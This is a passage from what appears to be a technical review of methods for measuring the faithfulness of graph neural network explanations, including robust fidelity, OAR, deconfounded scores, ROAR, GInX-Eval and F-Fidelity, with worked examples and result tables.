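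This fits the idea that a tight size limit leaves even important edges without a stable signal. But the experiment doesn't observe the signals directly, and because neighbouring edges share a node, their scores would tend to change together under many other hypotheses too.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct explanations. Their method, Self-Denoising, lowers each edge's first score $m^{(1)}$ in proportion to its change on the second pass:

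$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

With $\eta=1$, a background edge that scores 0.90 and then 0.40 gets an adjusted score of 0.45. A motif edge that scores 0.80 and then 0.78 gets 0.78, so it now ranks first. Across four self-explaining models and four datasets, AUC-ROC rose in all 16 combinations, by up to 0.039, with about 4–6% more computation. Many of the gains were small, such as the increase from 0.993 to 0.994 for GSAT on BA-2motifs.

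The effect on faithfulness is less clear. In most of these models, the classifier used the first set of weights to make its prediction. If an edge had a weight of 0.90, the classifier used 0.90, even if that weight later proved unstable. Lowering the weight afterwards can therefore make the explanation a less accurate record of the computation.

The fidelity results were mixed. For an attention-based model on mutagenicity data, the share of predictions that changed when the model received only the explanation rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. Tai and colleagues attribute such results partly to distribution shift, because the corrected weights differ from those the model was trained on, and partly to the metric, which gives better scores to large explanations. They reduce the shift by retraining the classifier for ten passes on the corrected explanations, which again changes the model being explained.

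## Measuring faithfulness with the original model left unchanged

Tai and colleagues' corrected edge rankings agreed better with the known motifs but sometimes got worse fidelity scores. Tai and colleagues consider fidelity a poor measure of such corrections and rely mainly on AUC-ROC against human annotations. This comparison requires a known motif and measures agreement with the ground truth, but an explanation can be faithful to the model without matching the ground truth. Most users need a score computed from the target model itself.

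Robust fidelity, OAR and the deconfounded score are meant to measure faithfulness without changing the model. Each is designed to run the model on nearly complete graphs instead of isolated fragments.

### How a score can repeat the explainer's mistake

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search for subgraphs that preserve the model's prediction, and Fid- measures how well a subgraph does this. If the model wrongly assigns a high probability to an irrelevant fragment, the explainer tends to select that fragment, which then gets a good Fid- score.

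In Wu and colleagues' example graph from TR3, the model gave a lower probability to the house alone than to a less relevant subgraph. If the model gave the whole graph a probability of 0.958, the average for that dataset, Fid- would be 0.75 for the house and 0.26 for the other subgraph.

Fid+ uses the complement, which is not in these explainers' losses but can be just as unlike the training graphs. For the MUTAG molecule with a deliberately misleading explanation, Zheng and colleagues report a Fid+ of 0.619 for the correct chemical group and 0.697 for the misleading subgraph. The overall score, Fid+ minus Fid-, was −0.008 for the correct group and 0.727 for the misleading subgraph.

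Researchers still use both scores routinely. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) reports them for explanations of matched size, warns that distribution shift may affect them, and uses them only to compare methods under the same deletions. The model's errors cancel out in such a comparison only if they are the same for every fragment. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), evaluations often ignore the shift.

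*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reverses the usual names in its formulas, using Fid+ for the test that keeps the explanation and Fid- for the test that removes it.

### Deleting a few edges at a time

Robust fidelity, the corrected version that Zheng and colleagues propose, starts from a standard for what a score should do. Let $I_\Psi$ be the information about the model's prediction that an explanation function $\Psi$ leaves unaccounted for. A score is well-behaved if it ranks any two explanation functions in the order of this quantity:

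$$I_{\Psi_1}\le I_{\Psi_2}\iff \mathrm{Fid}(f,\Psi_1)\ge\mathrm{Fid}(f,\Psi_2)$$

Estimating $I_\Psi$ is infeasible for most real data, so the standard is useful mainly in proofs. Zheng and colleagues prove that the ordinary overall score meets it in one simple setting, where every graph on $n$ nodes can occur and the classifier checks only for a fixed subgraph. Every fragment is possible in that setting, so the mismatch does no harm. The score can fail in other settings, as it does with their classifier that rejects a bare cycle for having too few edges.

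The robust scores delete only a sample of the edges. Let $E_\alpha$ be a random sampler that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. Then

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)_Y-f\big(G-E_{\alpha_1}(G_{exp})\big)_Y\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)_Y-f\big(G_{exp}+E_{\alpha_2}(G-G_{exp})\big)_Y\big]$$

Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives the ordinary scores. Setting $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$ leaves the graph intact, so both scores are zero for every explanation. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, and average over 50 random draws per graph.

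If a graph has 25 edges and the explanation is a house formed by 6 of them, robust Fid+ removes an average of 0.6 edges from the house. It removes none with probability $0.9^6=0.53$, exactly one with probability 0.35, and two or more with probability 0.11. Robust Fid- keeps the house whole and removes an average of 1.9 of the other 19 edges. The altered graphs therefore stay close to the original.

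Zheng and colleagues assume a formula for how the model's accuracy decays. With $\delta=0.5$, the formula gives an accuracy of about 71% on a graph one edge away from a typical one, compared with 22% on the house alone.

The drawback of the robust score is its weaker signal. Suppose an ideal classifier gives "house" a probability of 1 when all six edges are present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary overall score is 1 for the house and −1 for six background edges. The robust score is 0.47 for the house and −0.47 for the background edges, because 53% of the draws leave the house intact.

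Real models usually respond less sharply to one missing edge. In the BA-2motifs case study, the correct motif had a robust Fid+ of 0.169, while a misleading subgraph had 0.009. The ordinary Fid+ was within 0.012 of zero for both, so the robust version was clearly better at telling them apart.

On the MUTAG molecule the improvement is smaller. Robust Fid+ was 0.092 for the correct group and 0.056 for the misleading subgraph, and robust Fid- was 0.303 and 0.352, respectively. Both differences now favour the correct group, but dropping a tenth of the other edges still lowered the probability by 0.303 with the group intact. Either the model relies on the rest of this molecule, or it is unstable under small deletions.

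### What the robust scores measure

When $\alpha_1=1-\alpha_2=\alpha$ is small, most draws that change the graph remove a single edge. The definitions then imply, approximately,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha,+}\approx\alpha\sum_{e\in G_{exp}}\Delta_e,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{1-\alpha,-}\approx\alpha\sum_{e\notin G_{exp}}\Delta_e,\qquad \Delta_e=f(G)_Y-f(G-e)_Y$$

The occlusion score of edge $e$ is $\Delta_e$, the drop in probability when only that edge is removed. Robust fidelity is therefore close to a test of whether an explanation contains the edges with the largest scores.

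If the approximation holds, the two robust scores have about the same sum for every explanation of a given graph. On the MUTAG molecule, the sums are 0.395 for the correct group and 0.408 for the misleading subgraph. They differ more on the BA-2motifs graph (0.171 and 0.112), where combinations of deletions evidently matter. When the sums are close, robust Fid+ and robust Fid- measure nearly the same thing, so agreement between the two scores is weak confirmation.

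Single deletions miss redundant evidence. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the prediction, and the explanation contains both. Removing the whole explanation should change the prediction, but removing each bond with probability 0.1 breaks both groups only 3.6% of the time, so robust Fid+ can't exceed 0.036.

Larger explanations still have an advantage. With the ideal house classifier, an explanation that consists of the whole graph has the same robust Fid+ as the house, 0.47, and a robust Fid- of exactly 0, so it ties with the correct explanation. If background edges also affect the prediction, the whole graph usually scores better. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, like the ordinary ones, have this limitation.

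They also offer a theorem, Proposition 3, which says that the robust overall score is well-behaved under certain conditions. Each class has its own motif, and the explanation function outputs the correct motif with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The model must be almost perfect on slightly altered graphs. The deletion rate is

$$\alpha_1=1-\alpha_2=\frac{k}{2n^2}$$

where $k$ is smaller than the number of edges in the smallest motif. As the graphs grow, $k$ must grow more slowly than $n$, so the rate shrinks to zero.

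For BA-2motifs, $n$ is 25 and the smaller motif has 5 edges, so $k$ is at most 4 and the rate at most 0.0032. The experiments use a rate about 30 times higher. At 0.0032, a house would lose an edge in only 1.9% of draws, so a score that followed the theorem would be very noisy.

The theorem also compares a correct explanation only with an empty one, whereas a user has to choose between different subgraphs. The proof shows only that a lower bound on the score rises with $p$, not that the score itself does. The conclusion is plausible for an accurate model, but the support for a rate of 0.1 comes from experiments.

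### Agreement with the true motif

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues degraded correct explanations by known amounts. They removed a share $\beta_1$ of the motif's edges and added a share $\beta_2$ of the background's edges, using values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each share. For each of the 36 combinations, they averaged the scores of ten random candidates. Then, for each value of $\beta_2$, they computed the rank correlation between the score and the edit distance, the number of edge changes between a candidate and the true motif.

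The table gives the average of these correlations. A perfect score would be −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid-. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are node-classification datasets whose motifs, six-node cycles and 3-by-3 grids respectively, are attached to a binary tree.

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
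| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores rank the candidates almost perfectly in seven of the eight rows. The ordinary scores do well on BA-2motifs and on MUTAG with a GIN, but nearly fail on MUTAG with a GCN. Their performance therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

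These correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because each is based on ranking only six averages. A single swap of neighbouring levels in one of the six series would produce a result of −0.990. The correlations show that the score orders average quality correctly, which is easier than judging the explanation of one graph.

The candidates also differ in size. Raising $\beta_1$ removes motif edges from the explanation, so robust Fid+ deletes fewer motif edges. By the approximation above, the score must then fall if deleting a motif edge lowers the probability on average. Comparing subgraphs of equal size would be a harder test, but ordinary Fid+ often fails even the easier one. On BA-2motifs with a GCN, it was highest for explanations that lacked half of the motif's edges.

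All the scores fail for the GIN on Tree-Grid, ranking the candidates in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN, which its designers intended for graph classification, generalises poorly on this task. But they report that its test accuracy is 97%, higher than the GCN's 94%.

Alternatively, the GIN may classify the nodes without relying on the grid's edges in the expected way. The scores could then be faithful to the model. Edit distance measures closeness to the true motif, which is only a proxy for faithfulness, so this test can't distinguish unfaithful scores from a model that doesn't use the whole motif.

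*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to separate the two standards by proving that, on some tasks, the smallest subgraph that distinguishes the classes has a faithfulness of zero. This happens because a faithful explanation must include every cause of the prediction. In the molecule with two nitro groups, for example, one group is enough to identify the class, but removing only that group doesn't change the prediction.

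The deletion rate $\alpha_1$ also matters. On Tree-Cycles with a GCN, the correlation for robust Fid+ became positive once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2, so the score ranked worse explanations higher. Zheng and colleagues could see this because they knew the motifs, but a user who doesn't know them would have to trust that a rate of 0.1 suits a new dataset.

Computing the robust scores with 50 draws took about 4 to 17 times as long as computing the ordinary ones. In an extended abstract, Zheng and colleagues concede that sampling reduces the mismatch but can't eliminate it.

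### Perturbing only the complement

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, develop a similar score from research on adversarial attacks. Junfeng Fang also led the work on CGE. The score starts from the smallest number of edge changes outside the explanation that would reverse the model's prediction. If the explanation contains everything that matters, an attacker who can change only the rest of the graph should find it difficult to reverse the prediction.

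The smallest attack is hard to find and may not exist, so they ask the opposite question: how much does the prediction change under random alterations to the complement? Their score, OAR (OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness, where OOD stands for out-of-distribution), has four steps:

1. Train a variational graph auto-encoder on the dataset.
2. Keep the explanation fixed and delete a preset number of other edges at random, many times over.
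3. Run the target model on each altered graph $G'_i$, and record the auto-encoder's reconstruction loss $L_i$.
4. Average the probabilities of the originally predicted class $\hat y$, with less weight on graphs that the auto-encoder reconstructs badly.

$$s=\sum_i w_i\,f(G'_i)_{\hat y},\qquad w_i=\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

The closer the average is to the original prediction, the better the explanation. The published algorithm uses only random deletions and involves no adversary, despite the name.

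Suppose three altered graphs have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the score is 0.72 instead of the plain average of 0.63. The third graph counts for less because it is harder to reconstruct.

Reweighting is sensible for molecules, since deleting one bond can break the rules of chemical valency. But the weights are relative, so if all three losses were ten times higher, the weights and the score would be the same. OAR can therefore give more weight to the more realistic of its altered graphs, but its score doesn't indicate when all of them are unrealistic.

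The simplified version, SimOAR, drops the auto-encoder and limits deletions to a small share of the edges. If it uses the same class and deletion rate as robust Fid-, it equals $f(G)_{\hat y}-\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}$ apart from details of the sampling. The two groups thus developed almost the same score at about the same time. SimOAR shares robust Fid-'s bias towards large explanations, because an explanation that covers the whole graph leaves nothing to delete.

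Small deletions can separate structures that always occur together. In the earlier example, every graph of one class contains a triangle and a square, and the target model uses only the triangle. If the explanation is the triangle, deleting edges outside it doesn't affect the prediction. If the explanation is the square, deleting each edge outside it with probability 0.1 breaks the triangle in 27% of draws. The score then falls, revealing a mistake that realistic completion can't expose.

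The auto-encoder could weaken this advantage. A graph with a square and a broken triangle never occurs in the data, so OAR may give it a low weight, although it is the most informative graph in the sample. SimOAR doesn't have this problem, but Fang and colleagues recommend it over OAR for other reasons, mainly that it is faster and doesn't depend on another opaque network.

### Treating the shift as a confounder

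Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE) instead uses a generator to complete the explanation. Wu and colleagues justify this score using causal inference. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. They introduce a variable $D$ for the distribution shift, which collectively represents the training data, the trained weights and the explainer. In their causal diagram, $D$ influences both the subgraph $G_s$ and the prediction $Y$, so the correlation between $G_s$ and $Y$ is partly causal and partly spurious.

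One normally removes confounding by holding the confounder fixed or averaging over it, but nobody observes $D$. Front-door adjustment, a technique due to Judea Pearl, works without observing it. It needs a third variable that transmits the whole effect of $G_s$ on $Y$ and that the confounder does not influence directly. Wu and colleagues use a completed graph $G^*$ that contains $G_s$:

$$P(Y\mid do(G_s))=\sum_{G^*}P(G^*\mid G_s)\sum_{G_s'}P(Y\mid G^*,G_s')\,P(G_s')$$

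The notation $do(G_s)$ denotes setting the subgraph by intervention. The outer sum runs over possible completions, and the inner sum averages over the subgraphs $G_s'$ that might have led to each one.

For a fixed target model, the inner sum makes no difference. The model receives only $G^*$, so its output is $f(G^*)$ whichever subgraph the completion came from. The formula reduces to

$$\sum_{G^*}P(G^*\mid G_s)\,f(G^*)_Y$$

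ProxyExplainer later used this average over completed graphs to train its explainer. Wu and colleagues argue that the extra adjustment distinguishes their score from FIDO, an earlier image method that uses the plain average. That could be true if the weights varied, but not when the task is to explain one trained network.

The assumptions behind the diagram are also questionable. $D$ includes the training data, and the generator learns from that data, so $D$ does influence $G^*$. For a fixed model, the subgraph entirely determines its own prediction, so there is no spurious link to remove. Averaging over realistic completions can still be useful without the causal argument.

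The generator is a variational graph auto-encoder that encodes both the whole graph and the subgraph, adds noise, and outputs edge probabilities from which it samples completed graphs. One loss brings together the encodings of graphs from the same class. Another comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated graphs from real ones. Because the encoder receives the whole graph and both losses use the class label, the completed graph can reveal the label even when the subgraph doesn't.

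Even with this help, completion raised the average probability for the correct motif by only 0.165 on TR3 and 0.144 on the digit graphs, less than a third of the gap between the bare motif and the whole graph.

One reason is that the generator can add edges only between nodes that are already in the explanation. A five-node house can have at most 10 edges, so it can never grow into a full-sized graph. The generator also learned to repair graphs that were more complete than the explanations. After masking, the training graphs kept 70% of their edges on TR3 and 40% on the digit graphs, while the explanations contained only 15% and 20%.

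The deconfounded score nevertheless ranked the six explainers much better than the ordinary score did on TR3 and the digit graphs. Its rank correlation with precision was 0.943 on both, while the ordinary score had almost no correlation. On the sentence graphs, its correlation with the volunteers' ranking was 0.714, only slightly higher than the ordinary score's.

The differences between the scores are small, though. On the digit graphs, the six explainers scored between 10.8% and 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, while their precision ranged from 2% to 58%. Four of the six scores were within about 0.2 percentage points of one another.

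The deconfounded score was much less informative for individual graphs. For GNNExplainer on the digit graphs, the score's correlation with precision across graphs was 0.17, up from −0.11 for the ordinary score. Wu and colleagues attribute the still-weak correlation to the generator.

### Conflicting comparisons

Fang and colleagues compared OAR and SimOAR with the deconfounded score and the ordinary one, which uses the prediction for the explanation alone. They ranked six explainers by each score and by recall, the share of motif edges that an explainer selects. The table gives their results, which match the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that a score puts in the same order as recall. A random ranking would average 0.5. (The paper calls the figure a Kendall correlation, but an ordinary Kendall correlation would be 0 for a random ranking.)

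| Dataset | Ordinary score | Deconfounded score | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3-motif | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Digit graphs | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MUTAG | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The digit row contains ranking errors. For instance, the paper ranks an explainer with a recall of 43.98% above one with 44.39%. Correcting the ranks gives 0.27 for both the ordinary and the deconfounded score, 0.87 for OAR and 1.00 for SimOAR. These corrections do not change the overall result.

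Fang and colleagues' result for the deconfounded score contradicts Wu and colleagues' result. Converted to the rank correlation Wu and colleagues used, it is 0.71 on TR3 and −0.54 on the digit graphs, whereas Wu and colleagues obtained 0.943 on both. The studies differ in two of the six explainers and in the target network on TR3, and Wu and colleagues used precision where Fang and colleagues used recall. The deconfounded score may therefore depend heavily on the network or on the explainers compared.

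This test wasn't independent, because Fang and colleagues were presenting a competing score, although three of them had also worked on the deconfounded score. A more informative comparison would come from a separate group, include robust fidelity, and use the same target models throughout.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem of explanation size by using random connected subgraphs with a fixed number of edges but different shares of the motif. They checked whether each score rose with that share. OAR and SimOAR did so much more consistently than the ordinary and deconfounded scores, which fell as the share rose among subgraphs that already contained much of the motif.

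Fang and colleagues also found that every molecule with a chlorine atom in their mutagenicity data contains the mutagenic NH₂ group. This association makes completion risky, because a generator tends to add NH₂ to a fragment that contains only chlorine. The model then predicts "mutagenic", and the chlorine appears to explain a prediction caused by the added NH₂.

The newer scores did worse on node classification. Across individual explanations, OAR's agreement with recall was between 0.44 and 0.56 on four datasets, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for the ordinary score. If these figures are also the share of pairs ordered correctly, OAR was close to a random ranking, which would score about 0.5, or less if some explanations tied on recall. Fang and colleagues also scored GSAT's explanations, but they used a separately trained GIN rather than the network that produced the explanations.

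*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) points out that corrections such as robust fidelity change how the evaluation alters a graph but leave the explanation unchanged. It also cites 2026 work by Azzolin and others that constructs explanations that score well without explaining the model.

Robust fidelity seems open to the same kind of exploitation. Occlusion, which deletes each edge in turn and keeps those with the largest effects, will score well on it almost by construction. But in the experiment by Faber and colleagues, occlusion ranked an edge outside any clique first, and that choice would tend to score well on robust fidelity too.

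## Measuring faithfulness by retraining or fine-tuning

Robust fidelity avoids unfamiliar graphs by deleting only a few edges at a time, so it can't test what happens when a whole explanation is missing. The alternative is to delete as many edges as the test requires, then train the network on the damaged graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy still falls, the deleted edges probably contained information about the label. STORE and CGE adapt a network to produce explanations, whereas the methods below do so to score existing ones.

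### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this test for images and named it ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It has four steps:

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, for example 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random initial weights on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues did this five times for each share.
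4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the explainer.

Retraining made a large difference in an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A network classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. More than four-fifths of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

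Three common gradient-based methods seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining they did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Two variants did much better than random. One combines the squared gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) applied ROAR to graph neural networks in *ZORRO* and say they know of no earlier work that did so. Their explainer selects nodes and node features that preserve a prediction when random values replace the other features. Their version of ROAR removes the same input features throughout the dataset and doesn't remove edges, so it tests a global ranking of features and doesn't show which edges matter.

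### Fine-tuning on damaged graphs

*GInX-Eval* applies the idea to edges. The explainer ranks the edges of every graph, and the procedure deletes the top 10%, then 20%, and so on. At each level $t$, it fine-tunes the target model on the damaged training graphs instead of training a new one from scratch. The score is the error rate on the damaged test graphs:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t)=1-\mathrm{accuracy}(t)$$

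A second score, EdgeRank, gives more credit for errors that appear early:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\ldots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If deleting the first 10% of edges raises the error rate by 0.3 and further deletions don't change it, EdgeRank is 0.3. If the same rise occurs instead between 50% and 60% of edges deleted, EdgeRank is 0.15.

In the same experiments, random explanations got the best ordinary fidelity score on BA-2motifs. On graphs made from images of the digits 0 and 1, the best score went to inverted explanations, which rank every edge outside the correct explanation above the edges inside it.

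A control experiment compared the true, inverted and random rankings on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains several houses or several grids. Unlike in BA-2motifs, neither shape contains the other. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three rankings. With fine-tuning, it fell sharply after 10% of the edges were removed under the true ranking and after 20% under the random ranking, but didn't fall under the inverted ranking.

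The results on MUTAG were similar. With 90% of the edges deleted in the true order, accuracy fell by 0.18 with fine-tuning and by 0.25 without it. Deleting edges in the inverted order lowered accuracy only for the model that had not been fine-tuned.

But deleting 90% of the edges is a poor test of a ranking on this dataset. The correct motif contains on average 3.9% of a molecule's edges, so about 96% of the deleted edges lie outside it, and the true ranking does not order those edges. *GInX-Eval* itself recommends comparing explainers at 10% on MUTAG, and at 20% or 30% on most of the other datasets.

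### Explainers compared with random rankings

According to *GInX-Eval*, deleting edges at random removed more information than deleting them by the rankings of occlusion, PGExplainer, the gradient methods GradCAM and Integrated Gradients, or RCExplainer, which looks for counterfactuals. GNNExplainer, GSAT, D4Explainer and PGMExplainer, which fits a simple probabilistic model to the network's predictions, did about as well as the random and true rankings. The paper is inconsistent about RCExplainer and PGExplainer, which it later describes as performing well on the GInX score.

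The random ranking is also a questionable baseline here, because on every dataset except Benzene it reduced performance about as much as the true ranking did. Even a perfect explainer would therefore have been "no better than random" on those datasets.

Random deletion does so much damage partly because a motif is easy to break. Deleting 30% of a graph's edges at random breaks a six-edge house motif in 88% of cases. An explainer that concentrates on the wrong region leaves the house intact, so it scores below random. Concentrating on the wrong region is a fault, but the comparison with random deletion doesn't show how much better than random a good explainer could be.

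Some graphs also contain information about the label in several places. On the digit graphs, accuracy barely fell after most edges were removed, probably because the node features show the digit without them. On such data, a GInX score that stays near its starting value doesn't show that the explainer is poor.

### Evidence that the original model didn't use

A retrained network may use different evidence from the target model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs were either useless to the model or redundant with others. They test several levels of removal because redundancy should show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed.

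The first part of the reply fails when a model relies on a shortcut. In the ladder example, suppose the usual pairing (houses on ladders, rings on trees) holds in only 95% of graphs, so the target model, which uses only the background, is 95% accurate. A faithful explanation would mark the ladders and trees, but after these are deleted, a retrained network can learn from the houses and rings and reach 100%. If the houses and rings are deleted instead, a retrained network can use only the backgrounds and reaches 95%. ROAR therefore ranks the explanation that marks the motifs higher, although the target model did not use them.

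Testing several levels doesn't help with the dataset where a triangle and a square always occur together. A retrained network stays accurate until both are removed, so the accuracy curve is the same whichever one the explainer ranks first. The curve therefore can't show which one the target model used.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar difficulty. They generated data with 16 features:

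$$\mathbf x=\frac{\mathbf a z}{10}+\mathbf d\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

Only four entries of $\mathbf a$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$, which determines the label. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16. When they removed the other 12 features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but the accuracy of retrained models didn't fall until they began removing the four informative ones. They conclude that retraining correctly identifies the inverted ranking as the worst possible.

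But a least-squares model gives weight to those 12 features because they let it estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the four informative features, so the original model did rely on them. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features are dispensable given the data, but the inverted ranking was not entirely wrong about the original model.

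*GInX-Eval* starts from the target model's weights, which should keep the new network closer to the old one, but it fine-tunes for up to 200 passes through the data, the same limit as the original training. The pseudocode also fine-tunes the previous level's network at each level, although the text describes fine-tuning the original model each time. In both versions, the network can still learn to use a house after its ladder has been removed.

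Retraining also scores explanations by the model's average accuracy, so an explainer could be badly wrong about one molecule and its score would hardly change. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR identifies the variables that matter to a model's accuracy, not those that matter to any specific prediction.

### Masks that give away the label

Another objection is that a network trained on graphs whose edges were removed according to explanations can learn to predict the label from which edges are missing. This can happen when the explainer chooses different kinds of edges for different classes, because each class then has a different pattern of missing edges.

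For example, suppose each graph consists of a 21-node tree joined by one edge to a four-node shape. The shape is a square in class 1 and a triangle with one extra edge attached in class 0. Both shapes have four edges, and the trees are the same in both classes. Deleting the shape's four edges, along with any nodes left without edges, leaves 22 nodes and 21 edges in either class. A retrained network then cannot distinguish the classes, so its accuracy is 50% and the explanation gets the best possible score.

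Now suppose that a second explainer also finds the whole shape but adds two irrelevant edges from the tree. In class 1 it always adds edges that lead to end nodes, and in class 0 it always adds edges between well-connected nodes. The damaged graphs compare as follows:

| Deleted edges | Class 1 | Class 0 | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape | 22 nodes, 21 edges | 22 nodes, 21 edges | 50% |
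| The shape and two tree edges | 20 nodes, 19 edges | 22 nodes, 19 edges | 100% |

The two extra edges were unrelated to the label before the explainer chose them. Deleting them creates the difference between the classes, so an explanation that contains everything relevant gets the worst possible score. PGExplainer could plausibly produce this pattern, for the same reason that its edge weights could reveal the label to STORE's surrogate.

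The reverse test, which keeps only the explanation and retrains on it, has the opposite fault. An explainer that kept one irrelevant edge from each class 1 graph and two from each class 0 graph would get a perfect score, because the new network could classify every graph correctly by counting edges.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) credit Yao Rong and colleagues with discovering this leakage in ROAR. Rong and colleagues' 2022 study was of images, where the outline of the removed pixels can contain enough information about the class to change the evaluation's result.

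The closest evidence for graphs is *GInX-Eval*'s comparison of two ways to remove edges. Hard removal deletes the edges, whereas soft removal keeps them in the graph but sets their weights to zero. Fine-tuned models lost roughly 0.1 of their accuracy under hard removal but only about 0.01 under soft removal.

This happens because, in the GIN variant used there, the message along an edge depends on the neighbour's vector plus a learned transformation of the edge weight. A weight of zero therefore changes the message but doesn't stop it. The network still receives the original structure, with the explainer's selected edges marked by their weights.

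Those marks may even help the model, since error rates fell instead of staying constant when soft removal followed the rankings of the worse explainers. One possible reason is that marking the irrelevant edges leaves the motif as the unmarked part of the graph. *GInX-Eval* similarly suggests that zeroing uninformative edges helps the model learn the class, and it uses hard removal for its main results.

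Its appendix reports that hard removal of 90% of MUTAG's edges lowers accuracy by 0.18 in one place and by 28% in another. The 28% may be the error rate, since a fall of 0.18 from the original accuracy of 90.7% would leave an error of about 27%. Read the same way, the 10% fall reported for soft removal would be an error rate of 10%, less than one point above the original error.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

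F-Fidelity, by the group behind robust fidelity, avoids this form of leakage by fine-tuning a copy of the target model before it uses any explanation. The copy is trained on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their elements removed at random. The removals don't depend on the class, so the copy can't learn to associate a pattern of gaps with a label. The same copy also works for every explainer, while ROAR needs new networks for each.

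The evaluation then removes random parts of the explanation, or of the complement, but never more than the copy experienced in training. For a graph with $M$ edges and an explanation of $s$ edges, the removal rates are

$$\alpha^+=\min\Big(\alpha,\frac{\beta M}{s}\Big),\qquad \alpha^-=\min\Big(\alpha,\frac{\beta M}{M-s}\Big)$$

Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. In a BA-2motifs graph with 26 edges, the limit is 2.6 edges, so at most two. Half of a six-edge house would be three edges and half of the other 20 edges would be ten, but the limit reduces both to two.

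The cap also helps account for the size of explanations, which ordinary fidelity does not. Once the explanation is large enough for the cap to apply, adding irrelevant edges spreads the same number of deletions over more edges, so fewer important edges are deleted. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the score for removing the explanation rises until $s$ reaches the number of most influential elements, and falls once $s$ exceeds both that number and $\beta M/\alpha$. In the BA-2motifs example, $\beta M/\alpha$ is 5.2, so the score should peak at six edges, the size of the house. For a nitro group in a 31-edge molecule, the theorem only places the peak somewhere between two and about six edges.

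The theorem assumes that the explainer ranks the elements correctly and that the fine-tuned copy gives the true label probability after small removals. If the ranking is wrong, the peak doesn't identify the right size.

The main experiments use images, time series and text, so they don't establish how well F-Fidelity works on graphs. Zheng and colleagues took explanations they expected to be good, replaced increasing shares of each with noise, and checked whether the scores ranked the resulting versions by how much noise they contained. The table gives the results for image networks when the evaluation removed the elements ranked as important. A value of −1 means the scores recovered the order perfectly, and 1 means they exactly reversed it.

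| Images and explainer | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

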